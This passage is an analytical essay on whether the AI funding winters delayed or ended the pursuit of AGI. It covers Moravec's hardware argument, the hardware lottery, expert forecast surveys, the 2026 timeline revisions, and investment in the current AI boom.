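The sums involved were tiny. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about a hundred times as much in a decade as CIFAR gave its neural network programme, and DeepMind's first large investment would have paid for about twenty Lisp machines. Someone who believes AGI is eventually inevitable can fairly conclude that large sponsors cannot end a goal by losing interest in it. An idea that needs only a few people, ordinary computers and some tolerance from a university can outlast several rounds of budget cuts. Backpropagation and the term "AGI" were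 each invented independently more than once, which suggests that the idea would often have come back even if one group had given up.

So few people held the goal of AGI in the 2000s that its route into industry can be traced almost person by person. Legg met the idea at Goertzel's failed company, Webmind, learned the theory from Hutter, and found funding from Thiel through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. If Webmind had never hired Legg, or Thiel had preferred another cause, large companies would still have bought neural networks after 2012, because the networks solved their existing problems in speech and vision. Those companies had no comparable commercial reason to aim at general intelligence. Somebody would probably have revived that goal once the networks became capable enough, but perhaps years later, and perhaps in a government laboratory or a university instead of a start-up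 whose investors expected AGI to transform the world.

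## Did the collapses delay AI or end it? The cases compared

Sponsors gave up on translation, speech recognition, self-driving vehicles and general intelligence at various times after 1966. New backers later took up all four goals, but mostly not the original methods. In the table, a revival means the return of substantial money or results, from any source.

| Case | Sponsor | Why support stopped | What ended | What survived | Time until revival | Did the old method return? |
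|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, mid-1960s | Mainly the US military | Nobody could train several layers; ARPA preferred symbolic AI | Most research groups | Scattered individuals | About 20 years, then a second slump until about 2012 | Yes, with better training |
| Machine translation, 1966 | US agencies | It cost more than human translators and read worse | Most US funding | Computational linguistics, a few projects | About 20 years | No |
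| British AI, 1973 | Science Research Council | Lighthill's doubts about general-purpose programs | Michie's leading role, much of the council's confidence | Research at Edinburgh | About 10 years | Partly, as knowledge-based systems |
| Speech understanding, 1976 | DARPA | Harpy was too restricted for military use | The planned follow-on | Statistical work at IBM | About 10 years | Only a minor strand, Markov models |
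| General AI as the field's aim, 1970s to 1990s | Researchers themselves | Embarrassing predictions; narrow problems were easier to finish | Talk of human-level machines in textbooks | Cyc and a few small groups | About 20 years | No |
| Expert systems and Lisp machines, 1987–1993 | Companies and their customers | Costly upkeep; cheaper workstations | Most of the vendors | Rules inside ordinary software | No revival as an industry | No |
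| Strategic Computing, 1988–1993 | DARPA | Budget cuts; new managers preferred fast computers | The Autonomous Land Vehicle, general-purpose shells | Navlab, speech recognition | A few years, for vehicles | No |
| Fifth Generation, 1992–1995 | Japanese government | The term ran out and companies did not want the results | Inference machines | Free software, other state computing research | No gap in state funding | No |

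The sponsors in the table stopped because the results disappointed them or because they wanted the money for something else. None stopped because it thought AI was too dangerous. The nearest thing to an exception is Eliezer Yudkowsky's tiny Singularity Institute, which gave up rushing to build a superintelligence because of the danger. The collapses are therefore almost no evidence about whether people would give up AI that worked.

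The return of four goals is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the revivals were not independent. Programs that learn from examples revived work on translation, speech recognition and driving, and then made general intelligence look feasible again. If nobody had made such learning work, all four goals might still be abandoned.

### Thirty years at the same speed

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best case that AI was only delayed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI "marked time" for thirty years because its researchers' computers got no faster. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) to work with throughout that period.

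Until 1990, AI researchers used improvements in hardware to buy cheaper computers instead of faster ones. In the 1960s, a machine with a good fraction of a MIPS cost a few million dollars. A laboratory could buy 1 MIPS for $100,000 by the early 1980s, for $10,000 by the middle of the decade, and for $1,000 in 1990. Many more people could have their own computers, but none of them could run a much bigger program. After 1990, researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper, and the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

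Programs became more capable as computers got faster. At about 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Chess is a rough control because computer companies wanted publicity and lent chess programmers their fastest machines. Chess programs improved steadily for forty years while the rest of AI seemed stuck.

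If Moravec is right, the funding collapses explain little of the wait, because the freeze he describes continued through the boom of the 1980s. On his account, extra money could also have saved only a limited amount of time. In an exchange in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson 1998), he estimated that taking the equipment from 99 per cent of AI sites and giving it to the other 1 per cent would have put those few about seven years ahead. That assumes computers double in power every year, as they were doing in the late 1990s. He says they doubled every two years in the 1970s, when a hundredfold advantage would have put those sites about thirteen years ahead. Such a large gain would have required firing nearly everyone in the field.

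The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or the best one, since some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a powerful parallel computer, before 1990. Moravec replied that when he ran his robot program on one in 1992, he never got more than about 40 MIPS from its 4,096 processors, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. That is a good answer, at least for programs like his.

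Hanson's other objection was harder to answer. Progress had tracked hardware in chess, vision, speech and handwriting, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need so much computing. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and a faster computer would not obviously supply it. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", which partly concedes the point. Later events supported him better than this reply did. Learning programs use computing power to extract knowledge from data, so the shortage of knowledge turned out to be partly a shortage of computing, which people writing rules by hand in 1985 had little reason to expect.

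In 1974, Moravec thought a determined government could skip the wait for powerful enough computers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls calculating that an effort on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme could connect a million of Intel's new chips within ten years, for a few billion dollars. The resulting machine would have done a trillion operations a second, his estimate at the time for the human brain. He later raised that estimate to 100 trillion, which means the machine would have had 1 per cent of the computing power it needed. Both estimates are very rough. Moravec based the first on a comparison of switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits, and the second on scaling up from the retina. Even so, they suggest that more patient sponsors in the 1970s would not have produced AGI in the 1980s.

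### Winners of the hardware lottery

For people who had spent their careers on Lisp machines, Japan's inference machines or handwritten rules, the collapses ended the work rather than delaying it. Nobody went back to either kind of machine, and apart from Cyc, no sizeable group went back to building a general intelligence out of handwritten rules.

Some of the approaches that lost out may have been unlucky. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are an example. They need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can be done at the same time, but the ordinary processors of the twentieth century mostly did one thing after another, which suited handwritten rules well enough. Companies later developed graphics chips for video games,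 and these happened to be good at the arithmetic that neural networks need.

This complicates Moravec's picture, because the kind of computing mattered as well as the amount. It also makes the timing of AI look rather accidental, since someone planning AI research in 1985 would not have thought to forecast demand for video games. But bad luck with hardware can't explain every failure. The Japanese government spent eleven years building computers specifically for logic programming, which still lost out to other approaches.

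Hooker worries that hardware lotteries delay progress by making good ideas look like failures, and that specialised chips now make it more expensive to try ideas that don't suit them. If so, a better route to AGI may be as neglected today as neural networks were in 1975, which is a reason to doubt any predicted date for AGI, including the pessimists'.

### Could GPT-2 have come a decade sooner?

Garrison Lovely's remark in The Guardian that the computing power for GPT-2 existed more than a decade early gives a neat test case. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight had worked through the arithmetic. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations. In November 2005 the world's most powerful computer, BlueGene/L at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, could do 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> a second. So the time needed was

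$$\frac{10^{21}}{2.8 \times 10^{14}} \approx 3.6 \text{ million seconds},$$

or about 41 days. The estimates of GPT-2's training that dynomight collected run from 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> to 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which would put the answer anywhere between 8 and 103 days. All of these figures assume that the machine ran at full speed. At a third of full speed, which is more realistic, the central estimate becomes four months.

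So Lovely is right about the computing power. But BlueGene/L cost $290 million, and its owners needed it for nuclear weapons research. If it lasted five years, 41 days of use would account for about $6.5 million of that price, more than half of what the Canadian programme that kept neural networks going received in a decade. By 2024, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), anyone could train a model of that class for around $20.

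No one in 2005 knew how to train GPT-2, either. Researchers had not yet invented the transformer design it uses or several of the methods that keep training stable. One of dynomight's readers also doubted that anyone could have collected the training text, 40 gigabytes from more than 8 million documents. The web already held plenty of text, so this was probably the smallest obstacle.

The missing methods don't settle the matter, because people might have invented them sooner if they had expected a reward. dynomight imagines a civilisation that collapses, rebuilds the technology of 2005 and remembers only that 10<sup>21</sup> operations and a great deal of text are enough to train a useful text generator. Its engineers would probably not wait for the computers of 2018. In our history nobody knew this beforehand. Cheaper computing allowed more experiments, and the good ones attracted the people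 and money that produced the methods. Even success did not convince everyone. The writer Gwern recalls that when OpenAI described GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, in May 2020, the consensus was that the paper was disappointing and the expense absurd.

The hardware to train GPT-2 existed in 2005, but almost everything else it needed was missing. A well-funded group that believed in the idea might have trained it several years early, perhaps around 2012, when graphics chips had made large networks practical. That supports Lovely's main point that people's beliefs and choices affect *when* a technology arrives. It gives less support to the hope that AGI will never arrive, because people now have the belief that was missing, and once someone has demonstrated a result, everyone else knows it is worth paying for.

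### A toy model of booms and revivals

People arguing about AI winters tend to conflate how long a slump lasts with whether it ends. A small calculation with invented numbers separates the two.

Suppose that every boom has the same probability $p$ of reaching AGI, and that a failed boom is followed by another one with probability $r$. Let $P$ be the chance of ever succeeding. Either the first boom succeeds, or it fails, another begins, and everything is back where it started:

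$$P = p + (1-p)\,r\,P, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,r}.$$

With $p = 1/3$, the chance of ever reaching AGI depends heavily on $r$:

| Chance that a failed boom is followed by another ($r$) | Chance of ever reaching AGI ($P$) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.33 |

The formula does not include the length of the winters, but that length affects the probability of AGI by a given date. Suppose each boom lasts ten years and another always follows ($r = 1$). If the winters last five years, the second boom ends in year 25, so there are two chances to succeed by year 30, and the probability of AGI by then is $1 - (2/3)^2$, or 56 per cent. If the winters last twenty years, the second boom does not end until year 40, and the probability by year 30 is 33 per cent. In both cases, AGI eventually arrives with probability 1.

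A collapse would count against AGI ever being built only if nobody anywhere took up the goal again. When one sponsor quits and another carries on, as happened repeatedly in the twentieth century, $r$ does not change.

The model favours the critics by holding $p$ constant. The chance of success has probably risen, because each boom has begun with far better computers and more data than the one before. But AGI is inevitable in the model only if the present boom is certain to succeed or $r$ stays at exactly 1 after every failure until a boom succeeds.

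The record cannot establish that $r$ is 1. Even counting both of Ewan Morrison's AI winters, it contains only two revivals. Two revivals in a row would happen 64 per cent of the time if $r$ were 0.8, and 25 per cent of the time even if it were 0.5.

### Slumps that nobody calls winters

The record is short, and it is biased toward fields that recovered. People call a slump a "winter" because the field later revived. A field that never recovers doesn't get that name, and nobody writes about its cycles of boom and bust.

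Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was one of the fields from which AI emerged. Thomas Haigh's counts in Communications of the ACM show that mentions of cybernetics, and of the related study of automata, fell sharply in English-language books during the 1970s while mentions of AI kept rising. Nobody speaks of a "cybernetics winter". A sample that consists of AI winters leaves out cybernetics by construction, and so makes revival look more certain than it is. (Cybernetics is not a clean case of extinction, though. Some of its ideas carried on in neural networks, so the name suffered more than the subject did.)

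The bias also works in the opposite direction, because a technology that seems to have ended may only be delayed. In 2000, someone drawing up the table at the start of this section would have listed general AI as finished and neural networks as a disappointment even after a second chance. Each "no" in the last column therefore means "not so far".

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, surveys technologies that people delayed or abandoned. Maas has put the full list at about 160 candidates, many of which still need investigation. Maas argues that abandoned technologies tend to end up as obscure footnotes and that later observers often assume these technologies could never have worked, so people underestimate how often societies hold back from developing a technology.

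Maas's list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It also includes Strategic Computing, which does not belong there if the question is whether work on a *technology* stopped. DARPA dropped the programme, but other people, and soon DARPA itself, kept working on speech recognition and self-driving vehicles.

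### Taxis, airliners, clones and bombs

A better estimate of how often abandoned technologies return requires cases from outside AI. A handful of cases is too few to establish a rate, but sorting them by why work stopped is informative.

| Technology | Why people held back | Has it returned? |
|---|---|---|
| London's electric taxis, 1897–1899 | High costs, breakdowns, slower than horses | Yes, in 2019 |
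| Apollo Moon missions | Funding dried up | The goal has, with new rockets |
| Concorde | High costs and a fatal crash | No |
| Penicillin, discovered 1928 | Nobody made a serious attempt to develop it | Yes, from 1939 |
| Human cloning | Ethics, and illness in cloned animals | No |
| Research on cooling the planet | A taboo among climate scientists | Papers since 2006, but no deployment |
| Most nuclear weapons programmes | Treaties, outside pressure, cost, domestic politics | Mostly not, but other states kept their weapons |

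Technologies that people drop because of cost or poor performance tend to come back when those problems ease. The London electric cabs had batteries that a hydraulic lift could swap in minutes, but Morrison notes that they were still slower than their horse-drawn rivals. Electric cabs returned when batteries were much better. The cost of supersonic flight has not improved as much as batteries have, and no airliner has replaced Concorde. Apollo looks a good deal like the AI cases. NASA no longer has the tooling to build the engines of its old Moon rocket, but it has taken up the same goal again using other methods.

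It is not always clear why a technology was delayed. According to Verfassungsblog, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to taste, because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring. Poor batteries are a simpler explanation, and later improvements in batteries also explain the revival. A delay can also have hardly any cause, even when the economic incentives are enormous. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that eleven years passed between Alexander Fleming's observation of penicillin and the first serious attempt to make a drug from it, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year.

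A technology that people drop by choice stays dropped only as long as they keep making that choice. Nobody has cloned a person, although the 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning was not binding and Lovely writes that it has been technically possible for more than a decade. Grace finds the restraint on cloning and genetic modification of people striking because countries have kept to it with no explicit agreement. Climate scientists, by contrast, avoided research on artificially cooling the planet only until 2006, when the eminent chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it. The number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years, according to Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023).

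Rick Korzekwa's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. The AI winters don't qualify, because the sponsors were worried about their own money. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* therefore puts them on a separate list of plausible cases that the group has not investigated, along with the delay in nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War.

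Even the deliberate cases are open to doubt. Korzekwa thinks the biggest problem is that it is often unclear who would have profited. Cooling the planet might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but nobody could charge for it. It is also hard to name a company or government that cloning would have made rich or powerful. Companies can charge for AI much more easily.

Nuclear weapons are the strongest example, because a state clearly gains something by building them. But nearly all the governments that abandoned weapons programmes did so after another state had built the bomb. Their decisions show that states can limit the spread of a dangerous technology, but a critic of inevitability needs cases where nobody built it at all. Human cloning is such a case, though the incentive to pursue it was weaker.

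The history of nuclear power suggests another reason why the AI winters ended. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of building plants by a roughly constant fraction. Then regulation and public opposition slowed construction, builders had fewer chances to learn, and costs rose. As Korzekwa argues, holding back the use of a technology can also hold back its development. AI largely avoided this problem because it depended on computers, and banks, engineers and gamers kept buying faster ones during every AI winter. The machines available to a neural network researcher in 2010 were many thousands of times more powerful than those available in 1990.

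The AI winters therefore resemble the case of the electric taxis. People gave up on a technology that did not work well enough, then returned to it when a key component improved. The winters give little reason to hope that people can choose to leave AI undeveloped, because nobody was trying to do that. Maas thinks past restraint was easier when a technology had a long development path with no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Japan's Fifth Generation project met the first two conditions almost perfectly. Maas judges all three to be weaker or absent for AI today.

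## The argument that AGI is always twenty years away

Sponsors lost patience with AI partly because its researchers kept missing their own deadlines. Many critics argue more generally that experts have put human-level AI about a generation away ever since the field began, that it has never arrived, and that nobody should therefore trust the people who now call it close.

### The early predictions

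The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes this argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Marvin Minsky soon predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation". Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, quotes another passage from 1960 in which Simon predicted that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years".

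The most extreme of the famous predictions appeared in 1970, when Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky maintained that the magazine had misquoted him, so Simon's prediction is a safer example for critics. Simon's twenty years ended in 1980, when one of the most admired AI programs in business was XCON, which checked orders for computer parts.

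Mitchell also explains why such errors might recur. When a program does something impressive in a narrow field, people tend to treat it as a first step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. If Mitchell is right, researchers can make real advances and still have no idea how much work remains. This argument is better than counting failed predictions because it gives a reason to expect more of them.

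In 2021, Mitchell listed self-driving cars and conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder to develop than people expected. Both are now in commercial use, which shows that a technology can be harder to develop than its promoters thought and still arrive soon after a critic points out the difficulty.

### Did experts always say twenty years?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the pattern on 95 dated predictions in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They found that people most often predicted AI would arrive 15 to 25 years from when they were writing, and that experts did so as much as anyone else. The experts also contradicted one another, and their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed.

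So the joke has some basis. Twenty years is soon enough to interest a sponsor and far enough away that the forecaster may have retired by then. But the most common range need not contain most of the predictions. Published predictions are also a skewed sample, because a researcher in 1985 who thought AGI was centuries away had little reason to publish a date.

AI Impacts later re-examined the same Singularity Institute collection and every survey on the subject it could find. *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace, 2015) charts most of the predictions but leaves out one for the year 3012. The recent surveys mostly pointed to the 2040s, then 25 to 35 years away.

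Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the history in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, and thought that people commonly exaggerate how widespread the early optimism was. He placed its peak between 1956 and about 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems. This agrees with the textbooks, which dropped the goal of human-level AI, and with Rodney Brooks's remark in 1991 that nobody talked about it any more. The record is poor, because some very eminent people were badly wrong for about fifteen years, but most of the field then stopped giving dates rather than repeating "twenty years" for six decades.

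### What the surveys show

Surveys are better evidence than collected quotations because they also reach people who would never have volunteered a prediction. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median estimate of a 50% chance of such AI by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

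AI Impacts has since surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences, receiving 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions barely changed, so the three surveys can be fairly compared. The researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that nothing disrupted science. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

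If AGI were always twenty years away, the predicted date would have to move back by one year every year. Subtracting the year of each survey from its median date shows whether it did:

| Survey | Year | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

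The median forecast went from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 years away in 2023, a fall of 21 years in seven. If it had stayed 45 years away, the 2023 median would have been 2068. The predicted date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* rounded the new distance to "20 years" in its headline, which made a sharp change of opinion sound like the old joke that AGI is always twenty years away.

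However, the dates themselves deserve little trust. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the 774 answers gave an even chance by 2116, down from 2164 the year before. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Yet asking about occupations produced a date 69 years later than asking about tasks, a gap almost five times as large as the change in the task forecast between the 2016 and 2023 surveys.

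Combining the answers into one forecast adds further uncertainty. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each researcher's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 2024). If three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2047 at 95, 20 and 5 per cent, the mean is 40 per cent but the median is 20. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field.

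The Forecasting Research Institute ran a newer survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that most experts on the panel expected AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050, which is again 24 years away. This figure does not continue the series from AI Impacts, because the institute had a different panel and asked a different question. It asked when more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that AGI here meant AI that outperforms the top 10 per cent of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

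### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

Few people could check a forecast for 2050 in time to learn from it, but the dates of many short-range predictions have already passed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2025, scored about eighteen months of these predictions. He found that the public and the superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

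The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but AI reached 94 per cent by September.

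Todd blames part of his error on a misreading of growth curves. If a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. Someone who sees the first step and expects another two points each time will predict 12 per cent after five steps. Five doublings take the score from 2 to 64 per cent. (No score can pass 100, so the doubling has to stop eventually.)

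Todd's findings suggest that the survey medians may be too late. The panel that puts AGI in 2050 is largely the same one that underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming. Its members may still be right about AGI, because a benchmark tests a small part of what people can do, and Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. But anyone who discounts forecasts because of past errors should count these underestimates too.

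Critics can instead point to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which had settled five of the "loudest public predictions" about AI by September 2026. Only one had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, written for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) uses Hinton's mistake as a reason to doubt today's warnings about AI.

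The five predictions are a small sample, and the site chose them because they were loud. Hinton's prediction was about jobs, which can survive even when the technology improves quickly. The site also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true. Todd agrees that AI company leaders have been too optimistic, but only slightly, and suggests that when they say six months, people should expect six to eighteen. Missing a deadline by a year refutes a claim of certainty, but it is much weaker evidence that AGI is decades away.

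### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and becomes superintelligent. The group's later revisions show that even careful forecasts are unstable.

At first, progress lagged behind the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that in January Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Voss also cites a 2025 survey of 475 researchers, 76 per cent of whom doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. To readers who had heard earlier predictions that AGI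 was twenty years away, this looked like another postponement.

Voss's article appeared in October, but Kokotajlo had started moving his dates closer in April. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of programming task AI can complete. Kokotajlo now thought this length doubled every 4 months rather than every 5.5, which raises its growth from about 4.5-fold to eightfold a year.

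A much larger revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

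All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. At that point a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a higher bar than AGI as defined here.

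Lifland and colleagues reached these dates by several methods. For example, extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending what AI company staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because much of it depends on METR's estimate for a single company, which METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, and they could not firmly explain why their earlier model had failed.

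Other forecasters moved the same way. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. In October Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The investor Nathan Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" in his annual *State of AI Report*. Lee complains that Benaich gave no definition, so nobody will be able to tell whether he was right.

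Forecasts that AGI was near have failed before, and Shannon was confident too, but he had no measurements of progress to extend and no recent forecasts to check himself against. Today's forecasters have both, and they have mostly underestimated the pace of recent progress. They still lack a tested way to extrapolate from measured progress to AGI, so the first-step fallacy remains a reasonable worry, though a weaker one now that AI does part of the research than when the first step was a chess program.

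### Why a bad record does not mean never

The record of failed predictions is a good reason to be uncertain both about claims that AGI is near and about claims that it is far off. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five such predictions, including Hubert Dreyfus's sceptical ones, and similarly recommends more uncertainty in every type of AI prediction. If experts cannot tell when AGI will come, they cannot rule out that it will come soon.

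The record gives no support to the view that AGI will never come. A forecast that proves worthless tells us nothing about its subject, so someone who throws out all the forecasts has to estimate the chance in another way. One crude method is Laplace's rule of succession, which uses only the number of past failures. If an attempt has failed in each of $n$ years, the rule gives the chance of success within the next $m$ years as

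$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

Researchers have pursued AI for 70 years, counting from the workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field in 1956. With $n = 70$ and $m = 20$, the chance of AGI within twenty years is 20/91, or 22 per cent. That ignores every expert, every survey and everything AI has learned to do. (The rule cannot prove eventual inevitability either. The chance approaches 1 as $m$ grows, but only because the rule assumes from the start that success is possible.)

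The record of past predictions most weakens the claim that AGI is inevitable by a particular date. Simon stated a deadline with complete confidence and was wrong, and nobody since has shown the accuracy needed to be certain about a particular year. The AI Futures Project does not claim such certainty, since its forecasts are probabilities and assume no major deliberate slowdown. Claims that AGI is certain by 2027 or 2030 go well beyond the best evidence.

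If the recent forecasts are even roughly right, it is harder to argue that AGI will miss a later deadline. If only one year of uninterrupted work remained at the end of 2026, AGI would arrive by the end of 2040 despite any interruption of up to thirteen years. A slump as long as the one that began in the late 1980s would still delay it past that date.

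## Private capital and product revenue in the deep-learning boom

Whether AGI misses another round of deadlines depends partly on whether AI could lose its funding again. Those who think it could not usually argue that the sources of funding have changed. In the twentieth century, DARPA, Britain's Science Research Council and Japan's trade ministry each funded much of their country's AI research, and each could end that support with a single decision. AI companies now have private investors, more than a billion users, and products that earn far more than expert systems did in the 1980s.

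### How much larger this boom is

The roughly $1 billion invested in expert systems in 1985 is about $2.9 billion in 2024 dollars. Senator cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put corporate investment in AI in 2024 at more than $252 billion. That is almost 90 times as much after inflation.

Spending has since risen much further. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that five technology companies will spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. At that rate, they spend as much in little more than a day as DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative did in ten years, even allowing for inflation. These totals are not strictly comparable, because Stanford's figure includes the purchase of whole companies, while the $828 billion pays for buildings and equipment, some of it for ordinary cloud services. But correcting for these differences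 could not close the gap between current spending and DARPA's.

However, much of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centres, so a handful of boards could cut AI spending sharply. The scale of this spending also gives only partial protection against another AI winter, because the more these companies spend, the more their customers must eventually pay to justify it.

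### Who is paying whom

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in annualised revenue (usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) by July 2026. In early 2023, OpenAI reportedly expected only $200 million for the whole year.

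Nvidia earned more in three months than OpenAI and Anthropic would in a year at July's rate. Its sales are good evidence of how much companies are investing in AI, but weak evidence of how much people will pay to use it.

AI companies also finance one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chipmaker invests in an AI laboratory, which rents computers from a cloud company, which buys chips from the chipmaker:

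| Payment | Amount | Whose revenue is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker buys shares in the laboratory | $10 billion | Nobody's |
| Customers pay the laboratory to use its AI | $3 billion | The laboratory's |
| The laboratory rents computers | $12 billion | The cloud company's |
| The cloud company buys chips | $9 billion | The chipmaker's |

The three companies report $24 billion of combined revenue, but customers outside the group paid only $3 billion. Some double counting is normal in any supply chain, since a baker's sales include the price of the flour. Here, unusually, the chipmaker supplied most of the money that came back to it as sales. If the chipmaker stopped investing, the laboratory could pay for only a quarter of the computers it rents.

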